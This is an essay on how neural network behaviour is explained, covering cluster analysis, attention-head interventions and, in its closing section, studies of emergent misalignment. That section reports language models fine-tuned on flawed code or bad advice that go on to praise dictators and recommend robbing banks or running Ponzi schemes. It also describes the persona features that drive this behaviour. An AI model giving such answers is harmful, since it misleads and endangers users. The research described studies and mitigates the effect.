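| Letter | P's hidden units | P's output | Q's hidden units | Q's output |
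|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.2 |
| t | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5, 0.7 | −0.2 |
| d | 0.1, 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.5, 0.9 | −0.4 |

In both networks, "a" is closest to "e" and "t" is closest to "d", so cluster analysis produces the same tree for both. But the hidden unit that varies in P stays constant in Q, and a researcher who compared the networks unit by unit would find nothing in common.

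Something similar can happen in larger networks. The philosopher John Sutton, following Paul Churchland, writes that networks with different random starting weights may end up with identical cluster analyses but entirely different weights. His chapter appears in *Perspectives on Cognitive Science* (1995, edited by Slezak, Caelli and Richard Clark).

### Laakso and Cottrell's measure of similarity

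Comparing trees by eye is imprecise, and in 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed a numerical test. They measured the distance between one network's hidden-layer activations for every pair of inputs, did the same for the other network, and calculated the correlation between the two lists of distances. A correlation of 1 means that the distances in one network rise linearly with those in the other. The test doesn't match individual units, so it works even if the networks have different numbers of hidden units.

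The lists for P and Q each contain six distances. The table also includes Network R, which groups "a" with "t" and "e" with "d".

| Pair of letters | Distance in P | Distance in Q | Distance in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and e | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| a and t | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a and d | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| e and t | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| e and d | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| t and d | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The correlation is 0.94 between P and Q and −0.44 between P and R. By this measure P and Q are very similar and P and R are not, although P and Q have different active units.

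Laakso and Cottrell applied the test to networks they had trained to classify colours. They found that the hidden layers were similar even when the networks received the colours in different codes or had different numbers of hidden units. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore denied that the results were relevant to whether similar arrangements also have similar meanings. We can ask whether the arrangement explains what the networks do without settling that dispute.

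However, the colour networks may have formed similar clusters simply because they had the same task. *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (Shea 2003) suggests that their hidden clusters were roughly the categories that the output layer had to produce. If so, citing the clusters adds little to saying that the networks sort colours correctly. Other networks have formed more informative groups. Geoffrey Hinton trained one to answer questions about family relationships, and its hidden layer became sensitive to people's age and nationality, which the training data didn't state.

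### What a grouping can explain about a single run

A cluster analysis describes many runs at once. When Network P receives the letter "e", its hidden units have the activations 0.8 and 0.5. Those activations don't show that "a" would have produced a similar pattern, or "t" a very different one. The grouping therefore can't have produced the answer about "e". Similarly, a year of records might show that a lift's loads fall into a light group and a heavy group, but the existence of those groups doesn't set off the lift's alarm on a given day.

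A single run can still have the property of falling within a cluster. Suppose P's vowel cluster contains every pattern in which the first unit is between 0.8 and 0.9. All these patterns make the output positive, so being in the cluster programs for the answer "vowel". But being in the cluster doesn't pass List and Menzies's test for making a difference, because the output would also be positive if the first unit were at 0.6, which is outside the cluster. Having the first unit above 0.5 is the property that makes the difference. Cluster analysis can't find that boundary, because it uses only the hidden activity, and the boundary depends on how the output unit responds to that activity.

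For the same reason, a shared grouping doesn't guarantee shared behaviour. If we gave P the output connection from Q, its output would be 0.5 minus the activation of its second hidden unit, which is 0 for every letter. P would group the letters exactly as before but give no answers. We can treat the output connection as part of the circumstances, like the knock that breaks a fragile glass, but then the grouping only partly explains why P and Q agree. The rest of the explanation is that each network's output connection suits its own hidden units.

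### Clark on competence models

Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, argues that the properties shared by a class of procedures can feature in psychological explanations. A competence model identifies such a class by describing the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. It can specify much more than which answers are right, but it leaves out the details of any particular procedure. For example, "add each column from the right and carry the tens" is true of someone who adds on paper and of someone who uses an abacus, but not of someone who has memorised all the sums.

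Cognitive scientists traditionally expected a system to work by using explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence model. Clark thinks networks complicate this view, and he compares two accounts of how. On a "Newtonian" account, which he takes from Paul Smolensky, the competence model describes an idealised part of the network's behaviour, but the network doesn't work by knowing the model. On a "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them contains the knowledge the model sets out.

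Researchers traditionally started with a competence model and then looked for a procedure that would fit it. With a neural network, they train it first and then work out how it solves the problem. Clark therefore called a fully interpreted cluster analysis "the nearest connectionist analogue to a classical competence theory", as Thornton (1994) reports in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*. In Clark's view, one advantage of training first is that researchers are less likely to assume that a network's processing must resemble conscious thought in sentences.

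Clark had already connected cluster analysis with Jackson and Pettit in his 1989 book *Microcognition*. According to Sutton, he held there that the cluster analysis "causally programmes the system's successful performance" but isn't part of any process explanation. The description is more general because it applies to networks with different weights, but it doesn't mention the weights at work in any of them.

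The argument about competence models has a similar structure, since a property common to a class of procedures is present whichever of them a system uses. But program explanation also requires that all or most of the procedures in the class produce the behaviour. With Q's output connection, P still groups the letters correctly but doesn't produce the behaviour, so the description "groups the letters into vowels and consonants" covers too large a class. A better description would be "groups them this way and has an output connection that separates the groups", although this comes closer to saying that the network gets the answers right.

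Clark thought a grouping counts if it is interesting and useful. Sutton objects that the theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, was both, but phlogiston didn't exist. In his view, a legitimate explanation must cite real, causally active properties that reduce to something at a lower level. He means a weak sense of reduction that allows the same property to consist in different states in different systems.

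Clusters seem to meet this standard easily, because we can calculate from a network's activations whether a pattern falls within one. Sutton's objection threatens Clark's defence of everyday beliefs more, since nobody has a similar calculation for them. On clusters, Sutton disagrees with Jackson and Pettit mainly about what to call a cause. Sutton credits a reducible property with causal powers, whereas Jackson and Pettit would say that only its realiser is efficacious.

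Churchland raised another difficulty, that learning operates on individual weights and not on clusters. Two networks with the same clusters might therefore change differently under the same further training. Their shared clusters could help explain why they agree now without giving us any reason to expect them to keep agreeing.

### Thornton's objection

Thornton argues that clusters may reveal more about the training data than about the network. His main example is a network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in English sentences. Cluster analysis of its hidden units separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and words for people from words for animals. The result seemed to show that the network had discovered grammar and some of the meanings of words.

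Steven Finch and Nick Chater then obtained very similar groups without a network. They counted which words occurred within two places of each common word in a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups. When they clustered the common words by these counts, the groups closely matched known categories of grammar and meaning, and in some cases were better than Elman's. Thornton concludes that analyses like Elman's "do not primarily tell us anything about the networks in question". He also notes that Finch and Chater had studied only one kind of data, and that their results bore directly on only one type of network.

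The objection offers a good explanation of why different networks have similar clusters. If the networks learned from the same data, we should expect them to reflect any strong patterns in it. But it doesn't follow that the clusters do nothing. Two charts of the same harbour will be alike whether or not a pilot steers by them. Similarly, the resemblance between two networks' clusters is no evidence either way about whether the networks use them.

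Shared cluster structure may not be evidence that the networks learned the clusters. Two inputs with similar codes tend to produce similar hidden activity whatever the weights are, so a network with random weights may already show some of the groups. Researchers can check by running the same cluster analysis on the raw inputs and on an untrained network. Only the similarity that training adds is evidence of what the networks learned.

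### Shea on why clusters matter causally

Shea gives a reason to think that networks do use their clusters. He argues that clusters are the vehicles of content in a hidden layer, which means that they are the states that carry information about the input. Part of his argument concerns what happens to hidden activity at the next layer. Suppose two inputs produce the hidden patterns $h$ and $h'$, and a unit in the next layer has incoming weights $w$. The difference between the totals that the unit receives from the two patterns has a limit:

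$$|w^\top h - w^\top h'| \le \|w\|\,\|h - h'\|.$$

The closer two patterns are in the hidden layer, the more similar their effects must be, so their closeness matters to what the network does next and isn't only useful for drawing diagrams.

Shea's further claim that closeness guarantees similar treatment whatever the weights are seems too strong. If a connection has a weight of 100, activations of 0.50 and 0.52 contribute 50 and 52 to the next unit's total, and a difference of 2 could easily determine whether that unit switches on. How close two patterns have to be for similar treatment depends on the size of the weights that follow.

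Patterns that are far apart can also have the same effect, as Shea accepts. Suppose Network P's second hidden unit, which has no influence on the output, is at 0 for capital letters and at 1 for small ones. The vowels and consonants are still 0.7 apart, but the capitals and small letters are now 1 apart. The broadest division in the cluster analysis tree would then be between capitals and small letters, although that difference has no effect on the output. So even the most prominent clusters can be by-products. To find out whether they are, a researcher has to move the hidden activity from one cluster to another and see whether the output changes.

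The other part of Shea's argument concerns inputs that weren't in the training set. Trained networks often classify these too, and the hidden activity they produce often falls within existing clusters. The exact pattern of activity may never have occurred before, so it can't be what the new input shares with the old ones. Shea explains this by proposing that the new input shares a task-relevant property with the training inputs in that cluster, and that the network uses the cluster to keep track of that property. If an input without the property lands in the cluster, the network has misrepresented it, and the answer will usually be wrong.

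This makes Thornton's statistics part of the explanation while still allowing the clusters to do causal work. The patterns in English text help explain how a network came to have a cluster for animate nouns, but they explain why it handles a particular new sentence correctly only if the sentence puts the network into a state that reflects those patterns. Shea's explanation works only if later layers respond to the cluster, so it needs the same check as before.

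Shea's argument is also compatible with Jackson and Pettit's view that the specific pattern alone causes the output. If nearby patterns would have had nearly the same effect, the cluster programs for the output, and Shea's argument helps explain why.

### Convergence between large models

Researchers now compare large models in much the same way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models become more alike internally as they grow and learn more tasks, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the "Platonic representation hypothesis" and suggested that the models become more alike because all their data come from the same world. Huh and colleagues present this as a discovery, though it had worried Thornton.

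Huh and colleagues compared models by checking whether each item had the same nearest neighbours in both. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 means complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues found further evidence of shared structure in models that turn a text into a list of numbers. They trained a system to convert one model's lists into another's without showing it both models' lists for the same text.

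Convergence between networks is a matter of degree. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues suggests that algorithms converge more than representations do. If so, a shared procedure may often best explain why two models agree, even when their clusters are only loosely alike.

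## Experiments that separate shared features from the features that drive output

The measures that compare two networks can also compare two contexts within one network. Opiełka and colleagues combined such a measure with interventions and found that the attention heads that represent a relation most consistently are largely different from the heads that drive the answers.

Their prompts covered seven relations between words: opposites, synonyms, translations, plurals, past tenses, categories (such as "apple" and "fruit") and effects (such as "rain" and "wet"). Each relation came in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French, and multiple choice in English. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. No prompt named the relation, so the model had to work it out from five solved examples, or three in multiple choice. The researchers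 tested two models from the Llama 3.1 family and two from the Qwen 2.5 family, each with between 7 and 72 billion weights.

### Two scores for an attention head

Eric Todd and colleagues had already devised a causal score for attention heads in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). It starts from a corrupted prompt, in which the examples no longer have a relation in common. For instance, "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small" might become "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small". When the prompt then asks about "clean", the model has little reason to answer "dirty". The researchers replace one head's output with $\bar{a}$, the head's average output on intact prompts for opposites, and measure how much more likely the right answer $y$ becomes:

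$$\mathrm{CIE}(a) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}) - P(y \mid \tilde{p}),$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the corrupted prompt. If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 5 to 30 per cent, the head scores 0.25 on that prompt. Opiełka and colleagues averaged each head's scores over all the relations and formats.

Their similarity score involves no intervention. They recorded a head's output on all 1,050 prompts and measured the cosine similarity of every two outputs, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. That makes 550,725 pairs. They then marked each pair with a 1 if both prompts involved the same relation, whatever their format, and with a 0 otherwise. The head's score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

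$$\mathrm{RSA}(a) = \rho\,(\text{similarity of outputs},\ \text{same relation or not}).$$

For example, a head scores high if its outputs for English opposites are more like its outputs for multiple-choice opposites than like its outputs for English synonyms.

A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest causal scores, meaning the heads that drive the answers. A concept vector is the same sum for the heads with the highest similarity scores, meaning the heads that represent the relation most consistently.

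### How far the two sets of heads overlap

The table lists how many heads appeared near the top of both rankings.

| Model | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The heads that drive output most strongly are not the most consistent ones, but heads with high causal scores are still more likely than others to have fairly high similarity scores. The top 20 heads on each measure have 1 head in common, and the top 100 have 28. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 20 would share 0.4 heads on average, and two random lists of 100 would share about 10.

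In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped prompts by question format, while concept vectors mostly grouped them by relation. Function vectors for prompts in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even though the prompts involved different relations. For a single relation, the function vectors for open-ended and multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. The function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer multiple-choice questions with a word from the list, so the need to answer with a letter doesn't explain the grouping. Concept vectors still carried some information about format, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a format.

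### Steering a model towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues also tested whether each kind of vector could change a model's answer. They wrote prompts that gave examples of two relations, such as three English words with their opposites and two with their French translations, and then a new word. Without intervention, the models tended to translate the new word. They then added a vector for opposites, $v$, to the model's state $h$ at one layer, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

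When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the start of the French word "salé", and only 2 per cent to "sweet". The table shows which continuations gained the most probability from each vector, in percentage points.

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
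| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". So the function vector from French prompts led to an opposite, but in French. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts led to the bracket before an answer's letter. The concept vector led to "sweet" every time. Across the other relations and models, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on which prompts they came from.

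The concept vector seems to supply the relation "opposite", and the prompt determines the language. To test whether the vector stood for "English opposite", the researchers wrote prompts that mixed Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. Concept vectors from English prompts made Spanish opposites more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive).

But when the prompt contained a word and no examples, concept vectors had almost no effect, whereas function vectors could still make the model perform the task. So a concept vector can apparently only strengthen a relation that the prompt already suggests.

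### The same driving heads with different outputs

Since function vectors differ so much between formats, one might expect each format to have its own driving heads. Opiełka and colleagues tested this by copying a head's average output from intact prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in another. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Copied from | Copied into | Largest effect of any head | Top five shared with function vector | Top five shared with concept vector |
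|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

No head from the concept vector was ever among the five strongest. In open-ended prompts, three or four of the top five were the usual driving heads, even when the copied outputs came from multiple-choice prompts. Copying into multiple-choice prompts barely worked, so it is weak evidence about which heads matter there. When the researchers ranked the heads for each format separately, three heads were in the top ten for all three formats, but six were in the top ten only for multiple choice, so the formats share some but not all of their driving heads.

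*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each model has a stable range of heads that make effective function vectors, and that this range is consistent across languages.

It may seem odd that a head's output from multiple choice can help with an English question if the outputs for the two formats are nearly at right angles. A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose a head's output is a list of four numbers, which stand for opposites, synonyms, the open-ended format and multiple choice:

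- opposites, open-ended: (1, 0, 3, 0)
- opposites, multiple choice: (1, 0, 0, 3)
- synonyms, multiple choice: (0, 1, 0, 3)

The two outputs for multiple choice have a cosine similarity of 0.9, even though they represent different relations, but the two outputs for opposites have a similarity of only 0.1, even though both contain the same number for opposites. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should reveal any shared representation of the relation. It does here, but the similarity of 0.1 is only slightly higher than the 0 between open-ended opposites and multiple-choice synonyms, and the difference would be easy to overlook.

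Davies would find part of what he wanted here, a common mechanism, because a few heads help produce the answers in every format. But the state of that mechanism is largely different in each format. If the heads' different outputs all represent opposites, then "the driving heads represent opposites" is a higher-level property that is realised in several ways. It would be causally inactive only in the sense that "over 600 kilograms" is inactive in setting off the lift alarm.

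But the property programs for the right answer only if it would lead to that answer whichever realiser was present. The steering results count against this, because the model output a bracket when the researchers added the realiser from multiple choice to an open-ended prompt. A narrower property would do better, such as "the driving heads represent opposites in a form that suits the prompt". An explanation using that property is still informative as long as we can say what makes a form suitable without mentioning the answer.

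### Detection or backup

The consistent heads are harder to classify. They are active after all if they detect the relation and pass it to the driving heads, as Opiełka and colleagues suggest they might. They are on standby if they belong to a backup circuit that doesn't interact with the driving heads. They might also be a by-product.

In an earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) found that concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. They inferred that the model detects a relation that later layers may or may not use. If later layers ignored the relation in those cases, its representation was a by-product there, though it may still affect the output in other cases. But the model could also have used the right relation and still picked the wrong word.

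Two findings make detection less likely. First, the consistent heads and the driving heads are, on average, in similar layers, and heads in the same layer work in parallel, so they can't pass information to each other. This finding isn't decisive, because a consistent head could affect a driving head just one layer later. Second, adding a concept vector to a prompt without examples didn't start the task, as it should have if detecting the relation were enough. Perhaps the driving heads need both information about the relation and examples of what an answer looks like.

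The backup and by-product hypotheses would both explain why the consistent heads had so little causal effect. But a good backup should keep the model working when the driving heads fail. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled the heads behind function vectors in 12 models by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. The models became much worse at learning a task from examples, so if there was a backup, it didn't fully take over. However, Opiełka and colleagues tested different models, and disabling up to 20 per cent of all heads may have disabled some of the backup too.

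A better test would remove the consistent heads, the driving heads and both sets together from the same model. In an idealised case, where the intact model gets every answer right and has no other way to do the task, the three hypotheses predict these percentages of right answers:

| Heads removed | Detection | Backup | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Consistent heads | 0 | 100 | 100 |
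| Driving heads | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test follows Gong and colleagues' method for finding backups. If the consistent heads are a backup, removing them does no damage while the driving heads are in place, but a lot once the driving heads are gone. If they are detectors, removing them does a lot of damage while the driving heads are in place and none once they are gone, because detectors affect the answer only through the driving heads. If they are a by-product, removing them never does any damage.

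The test also needs a control, because heavy damage of any kind might make other heads look important. Gong and colleagues compared the three main heads in GPT-2 small with 16 other sets of three whose removal did similar damage. After removing the main heads, they could pick out the known backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the other sets gave an average score of 0.40, so the backups stood out only when the researchers removed the main heads.

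A model may have several detectors for the same relation, so changing the output of one might not change the answer. It would therefore help to replace the consistent heads' outputs with ones from prompts about synonyms, then look at the driving heads directly. If the consistent heads are detectors, the driving heads' outputs should become more like their usual outputs for synonyms.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why it matters to look at intermediate steps as well as the final outcome. In its example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Someone who measured only survival would therefore conclude that the boulder did nothing, because an event can affect a step on which the outcome depends without changing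 the outcome.

### Examples and instructions

All the prompts so far taught the task with examples. Davidson and colleagues compared examples with written instructions on 50 datasets. To calculate causal scores for instructions, they replaced the corrupted examples with uninformative instructions, which were random strings of text, passages from an encyclopaedia or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, adding one of the resulting function vectors to a prompt with neither examples nor instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

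Davidson and colleagues correctly conclude that examples and instructions mostly engage different heads, since the two lists of 20 heads shared only seven in the smaller Llama models and four in the larger ones. But two random lists of 20 would share less than one head on average in either model, so the overlap is roughly ten times what chance would produce. The mechanisms seem to be different but related.

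Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors, using heads identified with one kind of prompt (instructions or examples) and activity recorded with the other. Accuracy fell either way, but usually by less when the heads came from instructions and the activity came from examples. The heads for instructions therefore seem to play a small part when a model learns from examples, while the heads for examples are less useful when it follows instructions. A head for examples comes closest to the stored sense of "inactive" while a model is following an instruction.

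Training history may explain why there are two mechanisms. Function vectors from examples worked well even in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Function vectors from instructions generally worked better in models further trained to follow instructions. This training didn't increase the number of shared heads, so it may have added a second mechanism for producing answers the model could already produce from examples.

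Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a common representation for examples and instructions. Their method first selects heads by causal score, so it could easily miss something like a concept vector. They could look for one by calculating similarity scores for prompts of both kinds.

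### Active parts that an intervention can miss

A head may seem inactive only because of the kind of intervention used. Mueller points out that removing one part at a time can miss two active parts that do the same job, because either part can produce the outcome without the other. He adds that nobody had yet demonstrated this exact kind of redundancy in large language models, where similar effects from different parts usually add together.

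Other studies have also found that models compensate for removed parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for it. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar effects when they disabled single attention heads in several families of models running on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word.

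Some of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from standby parts. Before a model produces its output, it rescales its internal state according to the state's overall size. Removing a head often makes the state smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what is left, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 per cent of the repair. The rescaling happens in every run, so a small effect from removing a head doesn't prove that a standby part has taken over.

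The causal score for function vectors has a different weakness. It measures the effect of adding a head's normal output to a run that lacks it, which detects heads that can restore the task by themselves. It can miss heads that are necessary but only work together with others. The consistent heads may be of this kind, which would explain both their low causal scores and why concept vectors fail without examples. To avoid such mistakes, Mueller recommends both removing a part's activity where it normally occurs and adding it where it doesn't.

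### Effects that an intervention can create

Interventions can also make an inactive feature look active. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers copy only one direction of a network's state. Suppose the state is two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 for all these prompts. Prompt A produces the state (1, 0) and prompt B produces (−1, 0), so the output is 0 for both.

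Now we copy the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ from A to B. The two states differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along that direction, so the new state is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (0, 1).$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The network treated A and B alike until we intervened, but this change can make it look as if we have found the feature that makes the network treat them differently. The first number is a by-product. Copying the direction linked it to the second number, which belongs to a pathway that exists in the weights but that neither prompt uses, so it is inactive in the stored sense.

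Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small, in a layer that contributes little to the task with Mary and John. They also think dormant pathways help explain why researchers can edit a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, in places where the model doesn't seem to store it. Other researchers dispute how often such pathways matter in practice.

We can detect the problem in the example by copying the whole state, which changes B's state to (1, 0) but leaves the output at 0. Copying only the other direction, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the output by −1, which exactly cancels the effect of the first direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that for small changes, the effects of copying directions at right angles to each other approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole state. So if one direction has a larger effect than the whole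 state, the other directions together must have an opposite effect.

This happens in real models, especially when researchers train a direction to maximise its effect. For film reviews in one small model, such a direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared.

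*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily interventions activate dormant pathways by planting some in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' decisions didn't change. Liu and Chen then trained directions to control whether a model chose "he" or "she". When the planted pathways were detectable from unusual activity in single units, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful interventions worked mainly through them.

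In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unusual activity. The figure was about 30 per cent in one grammar test on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Liu and Chen kept the search away from the directions most likely to matter. Their check can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range. So the danger seems to depend heavily on the type of intervention, and searching for a direction that works is riskier than copying activity that the model produced by itself.

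The evidence that some heads drive output is fairly strong. Opiełka and colleagues copied the average output of a whole head, without training a direction, and Yin and Steinhardt showed that removing such heads substantially harms performance. The evidence that concept vectors can steer a model is weaker, because Opiełka and colleagues tried several strengths and got the best results by adding the vectors at 10 or 15 times their normal size.

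*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often put a model into states it wouldn't reach in ordinary use. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. The concept vector's effect on "salty" shows that later layers can respond to a strong signal for opposites. To show that they normally respond to the consistent heads, researchers would need to find that swapping those heads' outputs at their natural strength changes the answer, or at least the activity of the driving heads.

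## Behaviour that one active feature explains, and behaviour that no single feature explains

The attention heads that represent a relation most consistently may do little to produce a model's answers. In other cases, a shared feature clearly drives what models do in many contexts. This seems to be true of emergent misalignment, an unexpected side effect of training on bad examples. Arithmetic seems to be different, because some language models get thousands of sums right with many small rules, none of which contributes to every answer.

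### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the prompts presented the insecure code as educational. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole explanation.

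Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what these models had in common, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into features, in this case 2.1 million. They picked 1,000 features whose activity had risen after fine-tuning and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether the model would start to misbehave. They then selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

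The most powerful of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation alone distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

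They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones, when it first trains on large amounts of text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then strengthens a bad character, because that makes such advice more likely, and the same character also recommends robbing banks. If this is right, emergent misalignment has the kind of common causal factor that Davies demanded.

Nadaf tested a similar idea on Qwen2.5-14B, starting before any fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in the model's activity reflected how the speaker was described. These differences were similar across four unrelated subjects, which gave Nadaf a small set of shared "persona" directions to remove or add.

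| Model and intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% |
| Persona directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random directions removed throughout fine-tuning | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added | up to 45.4% |

So the model didn't become misaligned without these directions, and adding them was enough to make it misaligned. However, removing them during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in the training examples. The intervention may therefore have removed its ability to play any bad character, rather than just a cause of misalignment. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Either other mechanisms could produce the behaviour by then or the later intervention was too weak, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

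### How widely models share the cause

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Anna Soligo and colleagues found very similar "misalignment directions" in models fine-tuned on different subjects, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. A misalignment direction is the average difference between a model's activity on misaligned answers and on aligned ones.

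Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared attention heads as well. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked the heads by how far they pushed the model along its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with that of the original model had these effects:

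| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers before | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy to another, they recovered between 59 and 119 per cent of the heads' usual effect on which of two fixed answers the model preferred. But they used only nine prompts in these tests. All three copies also started from the same model, so the results don't show that models with different starting weights would use corresponding heads.

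Li, Dai and colleagues challenge the idea that all emergent misalignment shares a single direction. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models fine-tuned on medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between the medical direction and the one from insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while removing the insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3 per cent.

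This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that the toxic persona feature was active in all their misaligned models, including those trained on insecure code, but the two results concern different models and different kinds of feature. A misalignment direction averages over everything that differs between bad and good answers, including subject and style. The two directions could therefore be nearly at right angles and still share a small part, like the driving heads' outputs in different formats. Wang and colleagues also found that insecure code activated the most unusual mixture of their ten features. Still, a small shared part wouldn't explain why removing the insecure-code direction made the medical model worse.

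*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also supports a looser kind of sharing. Fine-tuning strengthened the same types of feature in every model, such as those for sarcasm, manipulation and role play, and weakened those for refusal and empathy. But most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection to misalignment.

### What a program explanation adds to the persona feature

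If the toxic persona feature is active whenever a model gives a misaligned answer, a process explanation can cite that feature. A program explanation at the same level would add only that the feature's exact strength didn't matter, as long as it was high enough.

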